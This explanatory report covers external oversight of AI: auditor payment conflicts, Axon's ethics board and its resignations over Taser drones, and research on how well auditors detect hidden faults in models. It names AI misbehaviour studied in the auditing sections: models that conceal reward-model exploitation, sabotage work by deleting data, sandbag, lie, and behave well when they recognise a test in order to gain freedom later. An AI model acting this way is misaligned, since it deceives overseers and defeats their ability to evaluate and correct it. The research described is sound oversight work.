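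*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When investors paid S&P, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Once issuers paid S&P instead, its ratings rose and the gap closed. A general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain this, since it would have raised Moody's ratings too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. In a 2011 summary of the study, the researchers put the average rise at a fifth of a rating category, which saved issuers about a tenth of a percentage point in interest.

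However, a higher rating is not necessarily wrong. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults after the change, and interpreted the higher ratings as more informative. The bond study comes closer than the Gujarat trial to isolating the effect of payment, but the trial gives better evidence of false reporting, because its researchers had a second measurement to compare with each report.

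*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews several studies of other markets, which support the view that a client's freedom to go elsewhere influences the auditor. Car owners are less likely to return to an emissions tester that has failed their car, and testers that also sell other services pass more cars that should fail. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were also more lenient with businesses they had inspected before.

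### How far the Gujarat results apply to AI

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because there were hundreds of plants to audit and dozens of firms that could do roughly the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and the organisations that employ them specialise. A lottery might assign experts on deception to test for biological risks. Drawing lots within each speciality would avoid this, but where only one or two organisations are qualified, the developer could easily guess which one would be assigned.

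Auditors also can't easily risk losing a developer as a client, because there are so few developers. Rules in other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. If every client paid the same fees, a firm would need at least ten clients to stay within the 10 per cent limit and seven to stay within the 15 per cent limit. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI auditors could easily meet such limits, although work for other kinds of companies would help.

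Yearly reassignment is also wasteful because auditors need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex fields such as financial auditing, where an auditor must first learn the client's books. Longer assignments would suit AI, but the study of supplier audits points to a risk when auditor and client get to know each other. Raji and colleagues report that evidence on forced rotation among financial auditors is mixed.

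A second team could back-check an AI evaluation on an exact copy of the model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But the Gujarat auditors and the colleges used the same standard methods, and AI evaluators have no comparable agreement on what to measure or how hard to try. A skilled evaluator may get a model to do something dangerous that another competent team misses. If the evaluator's pay depended on matching that team, it would lose money for the more important finding. Back-checks would work better for fixed tests, or for confirming that a reported failure occurs, than for open-ended searches.

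If a central pool paid auditors, they would no longer have to negotiate fees with developers, but they would still have to negotiate access. Even METR, which takes no fees, needs developers' permission to study unreleased models. Whoever assigns the auditor would therefore also need the power to make the developer grant access. Even perfectly accurate reports might change little without an enforcement power like the Board's power to cut off a plant's electricity.

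### Proposals for pooled funding and assigned auditors

Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors of AI systems, or that a central fund pay them. They cite the Gujarat trial in support, though they wrongly describe its pool as government money. The researchers raised the funds for the study. Raji and colleagues also want an oversight board modelled on the one that has supervised American accountants since the energy company Enron collapsed. The board could discipline AI auditors, require rotation and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit.

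Brundage and colleagues returned to the question in January 2026, pointing out that a fee that doesn't depend on the result isn't enough protection, because the auditor may still expect to lose future work if its report is harsh. They list several other possible payers, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors and an industry-wide levy. They endorse none of these, since there is little evidence on how well they work, but they call for progress in moving away from direct payment by the end of 2026.

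Every alternative payer has its own preferences. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which the investor client's position biased participants' ratings of a company, although less so when the company had more sophisticated investors. A levy administered by an industry body could leave developers collectively in charge. Brundage and colleagues are more hopeful about insurers, which lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer normally loses no more than the policy limit, so it has less reason to pay for a careful study of disasters that would cost far more than that.

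Evaluators could try back-checks before anyone settles who should pay them. A developer would keep a copy of each model version that outsiders had tested, and a second team would repeat a random sample of the fixed tests on that copy. The developer would have to agree in advance to let others choose the team and the sample, and to give the second team the same access as the first.

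## Advice without authority: Axon's AI ethics board

Advisory boards have no power comparable to that of Gujarat's pollution regulator, which could close a plant over a bad audit. Most boards also give their advice in private, so outsiders can rarely tell whether it changes anything. Axon, an American company, makes police body cameras and the Taser, a weapon that fires barbed probes and disables people with an electric shock. Its ethics board is unusually well documented because the members published their terms and some of their advice, and later explained why most of them had resigned.

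### The board's terms

Axon founded the board in April 2018 to advise it on AI products for the police. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) says the board's purpose was "not to formally approve particular products". By then the board had 11 members, with backgrounds in computer science, law, policing and civil liberties. Axon chose the first members and later added people the board suggested. The company offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, or $15,000 in all, though some members declined the meeting fees or gave them to charity.

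In return, Axon committed to operating principles. When it considered a technology with substantial ethical risks, it would give the board a chance to discuss the pros and cons before launching the product. It would also explain what its algorithms were for, how people might misuse them and what data it had trained them on. Members sent detailed questions to Axon's engineers and wrote in 2019 that the company had never failed to answer a request for information.

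The board's members could verify little of what Axon told them. For example, Axon said that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product, and the board reported this as the company's claim. The closest thing to an independent check was an ombudsperson, a board member whom Axon's employees could approach with concerns.

Members also signed non-disclosure agreements. They could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but not one that never reached production. If the board talked Axon out of an idea early on, the public might never hear of it, so the published record may understate the board's influence.

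More than 40 civil rights, technology and media groups wrote to the board before its first meeting, Fortune (2018) reported. They wanted it to declare real-time face recognition on body cameras unethical regardless of safeguards. They also warned that the process would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities. Axon had invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates to join the board, but most declined, some partly because of the non-disclosure agreements.

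### The advice Axon followed

Face recognition was the board's first large subject. The members examined three uses they expected to be less controversial than most: identifying drivers who had forgotten their licences, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local most-wanted list. All three proved more complicated than they had seemed. Nobody could tell the board how often police took drivers to the station just to confirm who they were, so it couldn't estimate the benefit of using face recognition to identify them.

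In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras. It performed poorly in real-world conditions, and worse for women, young people and people of colour. The members left open whether a better version could ever be justified. They asked Axon to commit publicly not to develop face-matching products.

Axon agreed, but its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, said only that it would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", in a statement quoted by Complex. Axon gave up fairly little by promising this if, as it had told the board, nobody there was building such a product. The promise still put the company on record against a technology that some competitors and police departments were rushing to adopt.

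The board's second report, in October 2019, covered licence-plate readers, cameras that record the number plates of passing cars. Axon had announced plans to enter this market, and the board responded by calling for regulation of the whole industry, according to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that staffed the board. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists promoting such legislation among the results of the members' work. It also credits the board with Axon's withdrawal of a new software tool that collected data from social media. The withdrawal is better evidence of influence than the face-recognition promise, because Axon gave up something it was already working on.

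The members added that Axon had rejected their advice "on some prior occasions", but gave no examples. Some disagreements were public. Axon initially held that it could not dictate how police forces used its products, but the board kept pressing it to design them to be hard to misuse. Barry Friedman, a law professor who chaired the board, also wanted the company to treat the community, rather than the police, as its customer. He told Balsamo (2022), in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, that this was "a painful struggle".

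### The vote on armed drones

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, its plan for a Taser that could be attached to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the review that followed, which lasted more than a year. The board considered only the use it found most persuasive. An ordinary Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so an officer facing an armed person may shoot instead of going closer. A flying Taser might save the armed person's life.

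The board then designed a trial with the safeguards it thought necessary. A lock would keep the weapon from firing until a supervisor had confirmed that its use complied with the rules. The public would have access to video of each incident, and a police force would need its legislature's approval to take part. The board would vote on whether this trial should go ahead, assuming Axon accepted every safeguard.

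Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce other kinds of force. Only three studies addressed cause and effect, and they disagreed. In Chicago, officers who received Tasers used force 10 per cent more often overall and did not use their guns less. A British study found that officers used force 23 per cent more often on shifts where some of them carried Tasers, though the more aggressive officers may have been the first to volunteer for them. In a Las Vegas training exercise, officers chose Tasers over more serious force, but they faced no real danger.

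In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the trial. The minority pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and thought a trial in a few cities was worth the risk. The majority doubted that the safeguards would hold in practice. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality. Many enforce their existing Taser rules poorly, and officers fired by one agency often find work at another. Axon had agreed to let the board publish a full report on its decision, and the members had just begun to write it.

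On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, and less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The drones might sit in school ceilings until a remote operator launched and steered them using the school's cameras. The board had discussed school shootings briefly but never evaluated this use, and for years it had warned Axon against real-time, persistent surveillance.

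Smith's 2019 book *The End of Killing* already contained a fictional scene in which a Taser drone stops a shooting at a daycare centre, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon therefore had about three years to ask its advisers about drones in schools.

Axon told the members of its plan shortly before the announcement, and they objected strongly. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult them first. The members regard the announcement as a breach of Axon's promise. The operating principles also promised a discussion while Axon was still considering a risky technology, and a last-minute warning hardly amounts to that. Axon could reply that it did tell the members, and that it was announcing only the start of development, not a product launch. The principles set no minimum notice and no penalty for ignoring them.

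### Resignation and the pause

The advisers first criticised the plan in public while remaining on the board, but Axon kept promoting it. On Sunday 5 June, board member Wael Abd-Almageed told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning from the 12-member board. Later that day, Smith announced that Axon was pausing the project "in light of feedback", according to Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). The nine published their statement on Monday, writing that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

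Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine had supported it. Someone could favour a cautious trial of armed drones and still find it intolerable that Axon had bypassed the board. (One of the nine was Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI and later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.)

Smith gave Balsamo a different account, saying he had meant to "initiate a conversation" and had gone public partly because he was dismayed that police at Uvalde waited more than an hour to confront the gunman. He regretted that the members had left before Axon could hear and address their technical questions. Axon had indeed not yet heard the board's full reasons for its vote, but it had chosen the date of the announcement itself. Friedman asked what the emergency was, since even on Axon's best timeline the drones were a couple of years away.

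The order of events suggests that the resignations helped bring about the pause. But there was plenty of other criticism that week, and Smith's phrase "in light of feedback" could refer to any of it.

### Axon's drones and advisers since 2022

The pause didn't end Axon's interest in armed drones. The Policing Project noted that Axon was promoting them again at its conference in January 2023. In July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones and ground robots, some of which can disorient people with noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. That September Axon told The Markup that it was still researching the Taser drone and had none for sale.

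Axon has since invested far more in drones that give police an early view of an incident. It has worked with the American drone maker Skydio since 2021. According to CNA's *Axon invests $1.2 billion more in drone maker Skydio* (2026), Axon announced in November 2026 that it would invest another $1.2 billion in Skydio, raising its stake to about 37 per cent, and become Skydio's exclusive distributor in the United States and Canada. Police1 reported that the exclusivity covers sales to public safety agencies.

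The ethics board disbanded soon after the resignations, and in September 2022 Axon replaced it with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. An Axon executive vice president led the council, which advised on "a limited number of products per year". A year later, The Markup found no public reports by the council and no copy of its operating principles. The old board's reports had also disappeared from Axon's website. In October 2026 Axon still described the council as independent and said it provided "ongoing input and feedback".

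Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing the technology on Axon's body cameras. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) presented this as a limited trial. In an Associated Press report carried by the Daily Herald, Smith called it "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, while Friedman objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting.

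The trial doesn't necessarily contradict the 2019 advice, which the board had promised to revisit if the technology became much more accurate and worked equally well for everyone. But the board no longer existed to judge, as it had intended, whether the technology met those conditions.

### How the advisers had influence

The board probably had the most influence when Axon consulted it early. A company can change a design easily before it has built anything, and the members urged other AI boards to insist on being involved at that stage. Early consultation works only if the company tells its advisers what it is planning, as the members learned before the drone affair. Axon's presentations took up much of their first meetings, and they once heard about a product only shortly before the meeting where they were to discuss it. Axon responded by sending briefings in advance.

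Published reasons can reach people the company does not control. The face-recognition report gave legislators arguments they could use against any manufacturer, and the members who resigned thought such openness was a large part of the board's value. After leaving, they published a 2023 report on the drones. The only product information in it is what Axon had already made public, but it sets out the proposed safeguards and the arguments on both sides of the vote.

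A company that sets up an ethics board and then ignores it may look worse than one that never had a board. When a charitable foundation asked Axon's shareholders to vote to end the drone project, it cited the company's failure to seek meaningful input from its own advisers. Advisers can also threaten a company's reputation by making it known that they might resign.

Suppose a company would gain 10 units by ignoring its advisers and lose 30 if they resigned en masse. It should listen if it thinks the chance of a mass resignation is above one in three. Once the advisers have resigned, the company has already taken the loss, so they can't use the same threat to influence its next project. The company can then appoint successors who are less likely to leave. If only the sharpest critic resigns, the remaining board may become more agreeable, so resignation puts the most pressure on the company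 when most of the board leaves together.

Resigning also ended the members' access. They had what they called "an unparalleled view" of the products police suppliers were considering, and could question the designers. Friedman later objected to the Edmonton trial through the press, when it was already under way. Advisers may hesitate to speak out for fear of losing access, but they can also wait too long, since access is of little use if the company stops consulting them.

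### Did the board mainly lend legitimacy?

Critics of corporate ethics boards suspect that the boards' main function is to make the company look responsible. Some of Axon's conduct fits this suspicion. In a 2019 release by the Policing Project, the board applauded Axon for declining to sell a product that Axon said it wasn't building. Axon mentions its current council in the standard company description at the end of its press releases, including one announcing a drone sale to police in Howard County, Maryland. In that release, Axon says that the council guides the design of its products, but doesn't say whether the council commented on drones.

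The original board did more than this, at least until 2022. The withdrawn social media tool is the strongest example, and Axon began training its staff on unconscious bias at the board's suggestion. Most of this evidence comes from the members, who had reason to believe their work had mattered. But they repeated the claim while publicly denouncing Axon, when they could easily have said the company had used them. Axon also seems to have kept its face-recognition promise for about six years.

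The board also had influence partly because it lent Axon legitimacy. The resignations embarrassed Axon because the company had benefited from its advisers' good name and could quickly lose that benefit. A board of unknown people would have lent it less credibility, and their resignations would have mattered less. But the board could not stop a project to which the chief executive was personally committed. None of the advice that Axon is known to have followed required it to give up an established product.

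### Boards at Google, DeepMind and OpenAI

Google announced an external council on AI ethics in March 2019 and cancelled it just over a week later, before it had met. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member had already declined to serve. The council never gave any advice, so the case doesn't show whether Google would have listened. The employees had no formal say over the membership, but they got the company to reverse its decision.

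DeepMind Health, part of Google's London-based AI subsidiary, gave its outside reviewers firmer terms. From 2016, an unpaid panel examined its work with British hospitals and had a budget to hire its own experts. The panel published reports in 2017 and 2018, and in the second it urged DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its relationship with Google. In November 2018, Google announced that it would move the team behind DeepMind's hospital app into its own health division, and the panel ended. Its budget and right to publish did not protect it, because its mandate covered a unit that the parent company could reorganise.

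OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025 to advise it and "pose questions" (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). Within hours, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, according to The Decoder. The council appears to have opposed the feature, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, citing the Wall Street Journal. In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely, saying that it wanted to concentrate on other products first and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. It still intended to release the feature, and its explanation doesn't establish whether the council's advice contributed to the delay.

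## How much auditors miss when they see less of a model

Axon's advisers could question its engineers but could do little to check the answers. Auditors of AI models can test the product themselves, though usually only from the outside. Researchers can measure how much auditors miss under this restriction only if they already know what there is to find. Several groups have therefore built models with known faults and given auditors different amounts of access to them.

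### The argument for looking inside

As of January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of the most advanced models had relied on black-box access and a few summary documents. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this left too much unseen. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. The auditor can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when a particular phrase appears. The auditor also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter in front of it.

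White-box access lets auditors search more systematically. Gradients, which show how small changes to the input or the weights would alter the output, can guide a program step by step towards a harmful reply. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues also proposed outside-the-box access, which covers code, training data, documents and the company's own test results.

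Even grey-box access can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who reads only the replies needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If the auditor can also see the model's output probabilities, they can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. This works less well if a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways.

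Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that more access and time should also reduce false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a suspicious test and learn its context. They would match access to the stakes, so black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a model with a large jump in ability would call for white-box access.

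Both papers argue from existing research, and neither reports a new experiment. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that would benefit from better access. Google, by contrast, told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

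In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access and shows how the system behaves in practice. They leave open when an auditor needs deeper access.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a fault and another group tries to find out what it is. Anthropic researchers published a well-known example in 2025. Their model had learned to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's replies during training as a stand-in for human judgement. It had also learned to conceal this, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). Four human teams investigated the model.

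Three of the teams discovered the model's objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through its programming interface failed (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

This result fits Casper's argument, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. Teams also differ in skill. Teams got either both the weights and the training data or neither, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

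Human teams can't replay the game once they know the answer, so in 2025 Anthropic gave the same challenge to AI agents, as described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. An agent with tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability (translating a model's activations into something a person can read) found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first theory, but when the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. The researchers had developed the agents on this same game, so the success rates may overstate how well the agents would do on other models.

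### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

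The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran every set-up 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second AI model to write many varied passages, which the audited model then continued outside the usual conversation format. It did not show the agent any of the model's internals. Two other tools that generated large numbers of varied prompts came next, at 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

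White-box tools helped less, and only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Success fell to 22.3 per cent overall with one tool, which adjusted the model's activations to make it more honest. Models adjusted this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

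Often the tool revealed the evidence but the agent failed to interpret it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. A tool that sorts activations into recognisable themes pointed to competitive programming, but the agents asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Anthropic reported a related problem in 2026 with the kind of interpretability tools it uses to assess new models. The tools' output usually included both a feature of the prompt and the behaviour it caused, but almost never identified the feature as the cause. A reader could usually find both in the transcript without the tools.

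*AuditBench* does not show that auditors can do without white-box access. Its best "black-box" tools required the auditor to bypass the conversation format or write the beginning of the model's reply, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. None of the tools let the agent fine-tune the model, and Casper and colleagues gave fine-tuning as one of the main reasons for deeper access. A more capable agent might also make better use of the model's internals. Still, the results are a warning that an auditor can gain white-box access and learn nothing from it.

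Ordinary testing can catch a model's fault when the model doesn't try to hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and the other two were harmless. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to study the results, and he classified all five models correctly.

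The agent's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but it got lost among thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder faults. The human found this evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Auditors therefore also need time from skilled readers, which they may lack even with generous access.

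### Can more data replace access?

Goyal and colleagues varied an auditor's resources more systematically. (Cen is the same researcher who had called black-box access the necessary minimum.) In their experiments the auditor is a probe, a small neural network trained for one auditing task. The probe receives whatever the auditor may see and returns a verdict, which the researchers compare with the truth. They trained it again for many combinations of three resources:

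- Access starts with the model's output alone. The next level adds the raw scores or probabilities behind the output. Further levels add hidden layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and output, beginning with the one closest to the output.
- Data is the number of queries the auditor can make, or the number of recorded exchanges it can study.
- Computing power is the number of adjustable values in the probe. This is a narrow measure, since a real auditor also needs computing power to run the model and search for revealing prompts, as the best tools in *AuditBench* did.

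The researchers then drew lines through the combinations of data and access that gave equally good audits. If a line joins a point with much data and little access to one with little data and much access, an auditor can make up for having less of one with more of the other. How far this was possible depended on the task.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the gap is 0.15. The researchers used artificial data to train 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into two categories. They allowed the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

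With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while full access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe also helped, especially when there were many queries. Access to the hidden layers adds little here because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, and the auditor's main difficulty is seeing enough of them. If an auditor simply compares approval rates, using half of n queries for each group, and about half of the applicants are approved, the typical error is about 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four queries and 0.1 for 100.

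In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's response to a different input. For example, a lender might report its decision on a similar applicant instead of the applicant the auditor asked about. The probe had to classify each response as genuine or not.

Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen substituted response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting as half. A probe that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and one that always ranks such pairs correctly scores 1.

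A probe that saw only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, however much data or computing power it had, because a false "approve" looks exactly like a true one. Giving the probe the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps traces of which input the model really processed. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly when the probe could see the internals.

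These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so with access, substitution could be detected, but not reliably. The result for predictions alone depends partly on the probe judging each response separately, whereas a human auditor could ask a series of related questions and look for contradictions. On the other hand, the developer in the experiment handed over the true internal values for the substituted input. A more determined cheat might falsify those too, although Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a single answer. The task also does not cover how to prove that the tested model is the one in use.

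### Detecting lies, and failing to detect new ones

The third task used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each had judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. It was trained on 100 to 3,000 transcripts.

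The table gives the average AUROC. The last column converts it into the share of lies an auditor would catch while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest replies. The conversion assumes that the probe's scores for lies and for honest replies are normally distributed with equal spread, which Goyal and colleagues don't claim.

| What the auditor has | AUROC | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts, no hidden layers | about 0.73 | 22% |
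| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 | 57% |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 | 63% |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 | 90% |

Thirty times as much data nearly made up for not seeing a hidden layer, but the best audit needed both the extra data and the access. Almost all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. For this task, a company could give auditors most of the benefit of access by revealing only the activations of that one layer.

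The averages hide large differences between models. With only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, a French company's model. Full access raised the score by 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. An access rule based on Gemma would give auditors too little access to Mistral.

The good results also depended on the auditor knowing what kind of lie to expect. Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie. In one, a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user with a harmful purpose. In another, it chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. In the third, it claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. Under the same assumption as the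 table, the share of lies caught would drop from about 95 to 15 per cent.

For lies of the second kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, and more access made the results slightly worse. More data also tended to make the probes worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. This is plausibly because they had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, and there is no such instruction when a model lies for another reason. An auditor looking for deception in a new model usually has no labelled examples of that model's lies, so a probe of this kind would probably score closer to 0.67 than to 0.98.

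Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five input values each, and that the third covered one type of audit with benchmark data. They describe their figures as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with given resources, because someone might design a better probe. But their trade-off maps plot the best of 64 runs, judged on the test data. This tends to overstate what an auditor could achieve, because the best of many scores includes some luck, as with the private variants on Chatbot Arena.

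The exact exchange rates may therefore not apply elsewhere, but the differences between tasks are useful when negotiating access. A client that won't open its model to a fairness auditor could reasonably offer many more queries instead. The same offer would do little to help an auditor who suspects that the answers are false.

### When the test is recognisable

More queries make an auditor's estimate more accurate only if the client's product behaves the same way for the auditor as for other users. In 2015, American regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, the controls worked less well, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The tests measured the exhaust correctly, but the results did not represent normal driving.

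AI developers could do something similar if they knew an auditor's questions. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows about black-box tests can change the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. SecureBio keeps some tasks private, which protects against this as long as they don't resemble the public ones too closely.

A language model may also learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. The developer's own tests would then mislead the developer too, and it could sign a false attestation in good faith. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, one saboteur considered in its written reasoning whether a request was real or a test, and noted that behaving well in a test might earn it more freedom later. It then refused the improper request. The auditors caught it because it had stated its hidden goal in the same reasoning. Charnock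 and colleagues report that Apollo Research raised a similar concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that showed little deception in tests. The low rate could have reflected honesty or awareness of being evaluated.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of an auditor's 1,000 tests, the auditor would see about 20 failures. If it recognised 95 per cent of them, the auditor would see about one and conclude that the fault was 20 times rarer than it is. Running 10,000 tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 20 times too low.

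Access to the model's internals might help. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that inspecting activations can reveal harmful abilities whatever setting the model is in. But the probes did poorly on unfamiliar lies, so the signs of deception that an auditor learns from staged examples may not appear in ordinary use. In the game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for models that hid their abilities during tests classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once it could train them.

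Treutlein and colleagues didn't include a saboteur built to notice tests and behave well in them, and they list this as future work. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how the same audit would fare against such a saboteur.

Researchers found the first signs of Volkswagen's deception by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them in ordinary traffic. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to compare records of its work for real users with its behaviour in tests. But an auditor who asks for those records meets some of the same objections as one who asks for the weights.

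## Checking a developer's own risk report: METR's reviews of Anthropic

A developer that won't give outsiders its records can study them itself and let an outsider check the result. Anthropic has done this since 2025 by writing risk reports, which set out its arguments and evidence about how dangerous its models are. METR published five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In one, it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the report didn't adequately support it.

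### Reviewing an argument

In these reviews, the developer chooses the claim, the reasoning and most of the evidence, and the reviewer tests whether the conclusion follows. METR picks out the main claims in a report and judges whether Anthropic has set out the evidence for each clearly, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees with the claim. It also grades the problems it finds as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion, while a critical issue probably would.

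METR can agree with a claim and still find the argument for it poor, because it also has evidence from its own tests of the same models.

In an independent assessment, the reviewer gathers evidence and builds its own case, as METR did in its 2026 inquiry at OpenAI and in its study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. This takes more time and access than reviewing a developer's argument. Reviewing an argument also has the advantage of requiring the developer to first commit to claims that could be wrong, which Brundage and colleagues found companies seldom do. But a reviewer can spot a gap in the reasoning more easily than an omitted fact. If a company knew of ten ways its model might cause harm and wrote about nine, a reviewer could find all nine arguments sound and still miss the greatest danger.

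### The pilot report, October 2025

Anthropic wrote its first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for obligations it might later take on. The report covered sabotage by misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer didn't intend. Such a model might spoil safety experiments or hide flaws in the company's code. Anthropic claimed that sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of catastrophe.

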